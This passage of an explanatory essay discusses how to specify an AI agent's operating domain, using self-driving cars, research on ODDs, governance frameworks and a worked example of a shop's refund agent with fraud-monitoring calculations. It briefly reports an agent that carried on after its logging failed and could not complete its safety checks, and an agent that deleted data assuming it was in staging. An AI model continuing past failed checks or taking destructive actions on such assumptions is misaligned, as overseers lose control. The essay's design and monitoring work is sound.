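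Waymo's temporary fix ran into this problem in May. The local newspaper AJC (2026) reported that Atlanta flooded so quickly that cars were in the water before the National Weather Service sent a flash flood advisory. One of its journalists was in a Waymo that got stuck three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* adds that an empty car got stuck before any of Waymo's other internal triggers could take effect. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

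Waymo needed to know whether there was water on the road, and the weather alerts, one of several inputs, were only indirect evidence of that. A burst water main would not appear in a weather alert, and Waymo did not answer when AJC asked what a car would do if one burst. The cars' sensors provide more direct evidence. Waymo (2025), writing about winter driving, describes each vehicle as a "mobile weather station" that can tell snow, slush and ice from ordinary road. But a car's sensors can detect a flood only once the car is near it.

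Detection also only helps if the system responds correctly. In April, the car detected the water and drove on. Microsoft's agent likewise continued after the logging service failed, even though it could no longer finish its safety checks. A vehicle that leaves its ODD should hand over to a person or stop safely. Microsoft now asks whether operations on any agent platform reliably stop being autonomous when their evidence is missing, out of date or ambiguous.

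### Limits that nobody described

A monitor can respond correctly and still watch for the wrong conditions. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 position paper by Ryan and McDermid, argues that the domain people describe can differ from the one a learned system handles. People describe an ODD in terms of rain, fog and road markings because these matter to human drivers. A neural network receives arrays of numbers and may have difficulty with entirely different things. In one of the paper's examples, an image recognition system labels street art on a building as a bus, an error that a list of weather conditions would not help anyone anticipate.

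They argue that more testing against the human description might fill a few gaps but could also give engineers false confidence. They propose building the system from the human description, then investigating the trained model to find its actual limits. Engineers could then revise the description and build better detectors for conditions outside it. They would retrain the model only for gaps that are both serious and hard to deal with in other ways, partly because retraining could change the limits again.

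The paper contains no experiment, and Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the proposal is. Engineers would have to translate a model's internal workings into conditions a safety analyst could use. They would also have to decide whether a brief departure from the real domain matters.

*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) looks for a system's limits without examining its internal workings. People first define categories of conditions and the options in each. A language model picks one option from every category, software turns the combination into a test input, and the system under test passes or fails. A statistical model uses the results to estimate where failures are likely and where its predictions are still uncertain. It also overrides the language model's choice of the next test on a set fraction of steps.

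The first trial used 100 combinations of ten digits and ten colours. The researchers trained image classifiers on data that deliberately left out every 7, everything in cyan, or ten random combinations. The method found failures much faster when they followed a pattern, as with a missing digit or colour, than when they were random. Without the overrides it finished sooner, but it was not guaranteed to cover all 100 combinations and might miss failures far from the others.

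The second trial tested a system that detects other aircraft from a plane's camera. The researchers used generated images animated with real flight paths, with 1,440 combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. Overrides based on the statistical model found failures faster than overrides that picked tests at random. Letting the language model query the statistical model directly worked worse than either kind of override, partly because the language model could repeat tests.

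These results suggest that testers can find some of a system's limits without trying everything. But the detector had no deliberately planted failures, so it is harder to judge what the search missed there. People also have to supply the categories, so the method would not have tried street art if nobody had included it. Martin and colleagues hope to remove this restriction in future work.

The shop could run a similar search on the refund agent, with categories such as the language of the email, the age of the order and the type of evidence. It might find that the agent handles printed receipts well but accepts almost any photograph of a handwritten one. The manager probably wouldn't have listed "handwritten receipts" as a feature of the environment before seeing that result. Changing the model could remove this weakness or introduce another.

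### A monitor for the refund agent

A monitor could then watch for more of these conditions, using the shop's emails and records:

| What the monitor could observe | What it might reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages, their language and the age of the orders | The January rush or customers from a new country | More lies in ordinary-looking messages |
| Share of refunds just below $100 | People who have learned the limit | False claims for typical amounts |
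| The same photograph in several claims | Copied evidence | A new forgery for each claim |
| Timeouts and repeated refund requests | Trouble at the payment service | A service that wrongly reports success |

All the misses occur because the monitor reads only emails. If honest and dishonest customers send emails that look alike, it must raise an alarm for both or neither. A better model may detect subtler differences, but the shop would still need evidence from outside the emails, such as inspections of returned goods.

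Suppose staff investigate 50 random messages a week and raise an alarm if at least eight prove fraudulent. With a share of fraud $p$, the chance of an alarm in a given week is

$$P(X \ge 8), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(50, p)$$

If $p$ is 8%, as in the earlier example, the chance of an alarm in any week is about 4%, or roughly two false alarms a year. If $p$ doubles to 16%, which is outside the agent's domain at a $100 cap, the chance is about 56%, so the alarm would take nearly two weeks on average. Until then, with 1,400 messages a week, the shop would lose about $1,120 a week, more than the $700 it tolerates, even though the agent stayed within its permissions.

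If staff investigated 200 messages a week instead, they would usually notice the change within the first week, but this would take four times the work. They would still miss any fraud they couldn't recognise themselves, and the calculation assumes the agent keeps paying only 5% of false claims.

Once the alarm went off, the manager could lower the refund cap to $50 while staff looked for the cause. With 16% fraud, that would reduce the expected loss to $400 per 1,000 messages, within the shop's tolerance, but staff would have to approve every refund over $50.

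## How can a specification record both without mixing them?

Lowering the refund cap when fraud rises works only if the manager has already decided how much fraud to allow under each cap. Neither a list of tools and permissions nor a description of the customers has a place for that rule. The manager could start from one of the forms or frameworks that several organisations have published for describing a company's agents.

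### Four ways of describing an agent

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies, proposes an "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile" with seven sections, which a company fills in for each agent in each workflow. The section on operating context covers the workflow, users, systems, tools, kinds of data, languages and jurisdictions, so the shop's refund tool and its customers would be listed together. The section is complete when the company has documented these things and the person responsible for the deployment has accepted them. The section doesn't require any limits, such as a maximum number of messages or share of fraud. A separate "misuse boundary statement" gives the conditions that put a deployment outside its intended use. This is the closest the profile comes to defining a domain, but the guide doesn't explain how to detect those conditions.

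*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, separates agent and environment more cleanly. It defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, which they can choose separately from the agent's capability and its operational environment. The essay proposes certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy allowed for an agent with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. Its example of a new environment is a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard. Both are software, so the example leaves unclear whether the shop's inbox would count as a new environment if it began to receive email from less honest people.

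IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from a Singapore government agency, advises companies to assess risk by considering both what the agent can do and the environment it works in, such as how much error the line of work tolerates and who maintains the systems the agent reads. The limits it then recommends apply only to the agent's tools, its autonomy, and how much damage it can do before somebody takes it offline. This advice is sensible, but following it leaves no record of the conditions under which those limits are strict enough.

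*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes 30 widely used agents in 45 fields each. For Claude Code, the "observation space" and "action space" fields both list the file system, bash commands and the Model Context Protocol. These entries describe how the agent interacts with its environment, but not what the files contain. The index could hardly include that, because it covers products and each customer's files are different.

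| | Mainly the agent | Mainly its world | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Permitted and prohibited actions; controls | Users, kinds of data, languages, jurisdictions | Systems and tools; the register of serious actions, which gives both reversibility and approver; test evidence |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Model, prompts, tools, level of autonomy | Operational environment | – |
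| IMDA | Model, instructions, memory, tools, controls; autonomy; range of actions | Line of work and its tolerance for error; complexity of the task | Access to sensitive data and outside systems; reversibility |
| Staufer and colleagues | Model, memory, action space, approval rules, sandboxing | Who uses the agent and for what | Observation space; known incidents |

None of the four presents an agent's configuration as its domain. The World Economic Forum's section on operating context comes closest, because a manager could write "support inbox, order lookup, refund tool" there and mistake it for a complete answer. More often, the environment has a heading but no limits, so nobody could tell whether the agent had left it.

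### The configuration record

The specification below is meant to fill that gap for the refund agent. All its numbers are invented. The first of its four parts is the configuration, which here means whatever the shop's manager and developers set for the agent.

The record needs a column for what enforces each setting. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent is technically able to do, the role its instructions give it, and what it has authority to do. A model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to prepare an order and request its execution. Instructions can steer the model away from doing this, but they don't make it impossible.

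| Setting | Value | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One fixed version | The harness checks the version before each session |
| Instructions | Follow the returns policy, version 12; handle only refunds | Nothing outside the model |
| Inbox | Read only; the 50 newest messages, with photographs, every four hours | Mailbox permissions and the harness |
| Orders | Read only | Database permissions |
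| Refunds | Up to $100 without approval, only to the card that paid, and never more than the order cost | The harness |
| Approval | Staff approve anything over $100; no answer means no refund | The harness |
| Retries | Up to two after a timeout, with the same identifier | The harness |
| Daily total | $10,000 | The harness |
| Memory | No notes between sessions | The harness |

The approval rule follows IMDA's advice to refuse an action by default when the people who should approve it can't be reached. The card rule prevents a stranger from redirecting a refund to themselves by email. A customer with a real order can still get a refund by lying, so the agent still breaks Meta's Rule of Two. The shop accepts that risk up to its tolerated loss of $500 per 1,000 messages.

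### The environment domain

The second part is the domain of this particular configuration. *Agentic Problem Frames* borrows a useful classification from Jackson, who sorted the parts of the world by how they respond to a machine:

- Causal parts, such as a booking service, react in a predictable way, but the agent still has to check that the change it asked for took place.
- "Biddable" parts, mainly people, can refuse. The agent can only propose something and wait for an answer.
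- Lexical parts are information such as manuals and logs, from which the agent has to retrieve the right passage.

These classes correspond roughly to target systems, counterparties and content sources, and they suggest a different way of observing each. Software can test a payment service every morning, but a person has to investigate customers' claims one at a time. The lexical class fits the shop less well, because the paper treats documents as fairly static knowledge, while a customer's email is a document that someone wrote to get money.

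| | Limit | How the shop observes it | What the agent does outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target system: payment service | At most 3 timeouts in the last 100 requests | The harness's log | Issues no new refunds and checks the status of unfinished ones |
| Target system: payment service | Pays only once if it receives the same identifier twice | Each morning the harness sends a $1 refund to the shop's own card twice | Stops retrying and passes every timeout to staff |
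| Target system: order records | At most 15 minutes behind the sales system | Time of the last update | Issues no refunds until the records catch up |
| Counterparties: customers | Private buyers in the shop's own country, with an order from the past 60 days | The order record | Passes the message to staff |
| Counterparties: customers | At most 10% of messages are fraudulent | Staff investigate 200 random messages a week, and 24 frauds count as a breach | Continues with a lower refund cap |
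| Counterparties: approvers | Reject at least 9 of 10 false claims | The manager plants 10 a month, which the harness never pays | Needs two members of staff to approve each refund over $100 |
| Content source: emails | In English, with no attachments except photographs | The harness checks the language and file type | Passes the message to staff |
| Content source: emails | At most 5 a week contain instructions aimed at the agent | A filter, plus the weekly sample | Needs approval for every refund |
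| Content source: inbox | At most 50 new messages between checks | A count of the mailbox | Checks the inbox more often |

The last column is configuration, since the manager decides what the agent should do. It is in this table only to keep each response next to its limit. A limit is of little use without a response. Hsu and colleagues count a claim about a domain as false if the agent carries on after leaving it.

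Some limits apply to one message and others to the whole deployment. If a customer writes in Portuguese, the agent is outside its domain for that message only and can answer the next one. If the payment service keeps timing out, every refund has to wait. A self-driving car has nothing quite like the first case, because it can't hand over control for one patch of fog and drive itself through the rest.

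The manager also has to choose how many frauds in the weekly sample count as a breach. A share of exactly 10% would give an average of 20 frauds in 200 messages, but the number varies by chance. With a threshold of 24, the shop would get a false alarm in about 3% of weeks if the true share stayed at 8%, and would have about a 95% chance of catching a rise to 16% in the first week. A rise to 11% would trigger the alarm in only about a third of weeks. The specification should therefore give both the limit and the threshold, because an agent can be outside the limit while the sample count stays below the threshold.

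Limits on content can matter even without an attack. IMDA describes an agent that the company Cyber Sierra built to fill in security questionnaires from a client's past answers and policies. It gave wrong answers when its sources included expired documents. The team solved this by recording each document's version and expiry date, so that only current ones reached the agent. A specification containing only "The agent may read the policy folder" would not have recorded this change.

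### Conditional limits

The third part connects the first two. In another of IMDA's cases, an agent runs the monthly payroll at the company Terminal 3. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that caps the total bank transfer at the base salaries plus a margin. The cap is part of the configuration, but its value depends on how much the company owes its staff that month.

The refund agent has three rules of this kind:

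| If the shop observes | then the configuration must be |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 24 frauds in the weekly sample of 200 | A refund cap of $100 or less |
| 24 to 39 frauds | A refund cap of $50 or less |
| 40 frauds or more | Staff approval for every refund |
| Up to 300 messages a day | An inbox check at least every 4 hours |
| 301 to 600 messages a day | An inbox check at least every 2 hours |
| Two payments in the morning's duplicate test | No retries |

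The refund caps come from the earlier calculation, in which a cap of $k$ dollars is acceptable if the share of fraud is at most $10/k$. The inbox rule follows from the 50 messages that the tool returns. If $n$ messages arrive evenly over a day and the agent checks every $h$ hours, it misses none as long as

$$\frac{nh}{24} \le 50$$

At 600 messages a day, $h$ can be at most 2. Customers don't write evenly throughout the day, so the harness also has to count the new messages at each check.

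The harness can apply a stricter setting by itself, but only the manager can relax it again. Lowering the cap by mistake means staff have to approve more refunds for a while, but raising it by mistake would lose the shop money that the payment service cannot return.

It might seem simpler to put these rules in one of the other two parts, but neither has room for them. A configuration record gives the cap as $100, and a domain gives the share of fraud as at most 10%. Neither entry alone says what should happen at 15%. The proposal by Hsu and colleagues runs into this problem. They write the scope of a deployment $D$ as

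$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

where $T$ is the level of autonomy, $O$ is the operational design domain, $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the permitted and prohibited kinds of action, and $C$ is the set of controls. Each has one value. To record that the cap depends on fraud, the shop would have to write one profile for each cap or describe the rule somewhere among the controls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* is closer to what the shop needs, because it treats an agent's effective authority as something that the governing system works out at a particular time, from the conditions that then apply.

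### What to test again

The last part sets out what the shop must do when something changes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would have a developer renew a certificate after a change on either side, with a faster procedure for minor updates. Hsu and colleagues want a profile to distinguish changes that void it, changes that require some new tests, and changes that have no effect. IMDA lists environmental triggers for a review, such as a new business context, separately from technical ones such as a model update. The shop can combine these ideas:

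| Change | What no longer holds | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The share of false claims that the agent pays, and so every limit on fraud | Tests the new version on saved messages with known answers |
| Refund cap above $100 | The same share, for larger claims | Tests the agent on larger false claims |
| Refund cap below $100 | Nothing | Records the date |
| New wording in the instructions | Possibly the agent's decisions | Repeats a sample of the saved messages |
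| New tool | The whole specification | Adds the systems and people the tool reaches to the domain, then tests everything |
| New payment company | Both limits on the payment service | Repeats the tests for timeouts and duplicates |
| Customers in a second country | Nothing for existing customers | Leaves the new customers to staff until it has tested the agent on their messages |
| The January rush, within every limit | Nothing | Carries on |
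| Six months with no other change | All measurements, because of their age | Repeats them |

A change in the environment doesn't require a new test if it stays within the domain's limits, because the domain is meant to define the conditions the agent can handle. But almost any change to the configuration could invalidate those limits, because they were set for the old configuration.

Keeping two records also saves work here. If 8% of the shop's messages are fraudulent, this is still true on the day the manager installs a new model, so staff don't have to investigate old messages again. They have to find out how many false claims the new model pays. If the shop changes its payment company instead, the figure for false claims survives and the tests of the payment service do not. A single result such as "the agent loses $400 per 1,000 messages" combines both facts, and the shop would have to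 measure it again after either change. (The saving is smaller if customers notice the new model and change their behaviour.)

For the same reason, the shop should label each test result with both the agent's configuration and the messages used in the test. The World Economic Forum requires companies to tie their evidence to a specific system configuration, which covers the first label. If the agent paid 5% of December's false claims, that result is evidence about the agent in that configuration and about those claims.

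The number of claims tested matters too. Suppose the shop tests a new model on 400 false claims and the model pays 20, or 5%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.3% to 7.6%. At 7.6%, the largest acceptable share of fraud with a $100 cap would be about 6.6% instead of 10%, and the shop's usual 8% would be outside the agent's domain. The manager could test more claims, lower the cap, or accept the uncertainty. Readers can judge a decision to accept it only if the specification includes the number of claims tested.

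Some changes to an agent's environment come from inside the shop. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a second agent, which protects revenue, blocks refunds above a certain amount. If the shop installed the second agent, some of the first agent's refunds would start to fail even though nobody had changed its settings. The person who installs an agent therefore needs to know which other agents' environments it will become part of.

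### Agents that could be used for anything

Unlike a refund agent, which has one job, a general-purpose agent may draft a letter and then reorganise a database. Nobody can list every environment it will work in, so writing down its operating domain may seem pointless.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that even general AI systems need an operational design domain, because without one, designers and deployers can't understand the constraints under which a system stops behaving as intended. It compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements. This is a good reason to want a domain, but it doesn't show that anyone can write one for an agent with many possible jobs.

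Hsu and colleagues take the difficulty more seriously in discussing platforms on which a company's staff build their own agents, such as one at the payments company Stripe that connects to more than a thousand skills and tools. The domain of such a platform is "open by construction", and a single profile for all of it would be "too broad to bind anything". They instead propose a baseline profile that sets a ceiling for every session on how autonomous an agent may be, which kinds of action the software leaves available, and which data the session can reach. A single session that breaks the ceiling refutes the claim that every session stays under it, and voids the profiles of all the agents that rest on that claim.

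A baseline profile is nearly all configuration. It covers only containment, not whether any agent's work is good. A company that wants to claim more can write an ordinary profile, with a domain, for each agent that staff build on the platform.

Another option is to sort the work as it arrives. IMDA describes how the software company Dayos gave an agent all its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

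The shop could do the same with a general-purpose agent by giving it authority only for listed kinds of work and sending everything else to a person. This makes the agent less useful, but the shop needs the limit because it doesn't know where the agent will work. The approach also depends on correct sorting. At Dayos, the agent itself rates each request's urgency and complexity, so it could misclassify a dangerous request as routine. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent seems to have made a similar mistake by assuming it was working in staging.

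### Facts that arrive too late

Some limits in the refund agent's domain depend on slow measurements. Suppose half of all messages become fraudulent the day after staff finish their weekly sample. With 1,400 messages a week and a $100 cap, the shop would expect to lose $3,500 before the next sample, five times what it tolerates. The domain's limits would have been correct all week, but staff would not have known that the agent was operating outside them.

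The manager can deal with this through the configuration. If a sudden rise to 50% is realistic, a $20 cap keeps the loss tolerable. Or the shop could hold each refund until the next sample arrives, much as Railway now delays deletions, but honest customers would then wait up to a week for their money. The manager may reasonably reject both options and accept the risk of one bad week. In that case, the specification should state the delay next to the limit, so that nobody mistakes a weekly check for a continuous one.

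Other facts can't be measured at all. The shop can count the hostile emails that its filter or its staff recognise, but not the ones that both miss. It is better to assume the worst about such facts and rely on a permission. The rule about cards, for example, works however many hostile emails arrive.

An assumption that nobody can check is still worth writing down. If the shop loses money in a week when every measurement was normal, an investigator can start with the entry "we assume that staff recognise most forged receipts".

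### When one list is better

The people who run an agent may not want two records and a table of rules between them. One list is better than two for a clerk who has to check each morning whether the refund agent is safe to start. The clerk needs to confirm that the payment service is working, last week's sample is below the threshold, and the model version and refund cap are right.

China's operational design condition is a good model. OpenODC, an open-source project, has turned the 2025 Chinese standard for it into a machine-readable format with 144 elements in seven categories. Five categories make up the ODD, and the other two cover the people in the vehicle and the vehicle itself. A manufacturer makes a single declaration, but the categories are in separate files. Each element is either permitted or not permitted and can be linked to other elements. An element that is not permitted can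 have an exit behaviour. The same data can also be shown in one view for developers and another for consumers.

The shop could likewise generate the clerk's list from its two records. For a small or low-risk deployment, it might keep only the combined list. The World Economic Forum lets companies decide how much detail they need based on the risk, and an agent that only drafts replies for staff to send probably doesn't need four tables.

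Each line of the specification should show whether somebody sets the fact or has to observe it, because that determines what can be done when something is wrong. The clerk can correct a wrong refund cap but has to wait if the payment service is down. An observed fact also needs a date, since "fraud below the threshold" may be six days old.

A combined list must also keep the conditional limits, which are easy to lose when every line has its own tick box. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* acknowledges that the kinds of condition in its ODD may interact, but treats each as something people can certify independently. At the shop, 15% fraud is acceptable with a $50 cap, and a $100 cap is acceptable with 8% fraud. A clerk who ticked "fraud at most 20%" and "cap at most $100" on separate lines would start the agent with 15% fraud and a $100 cap,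 and it would lose $750 per 1,000 messages.
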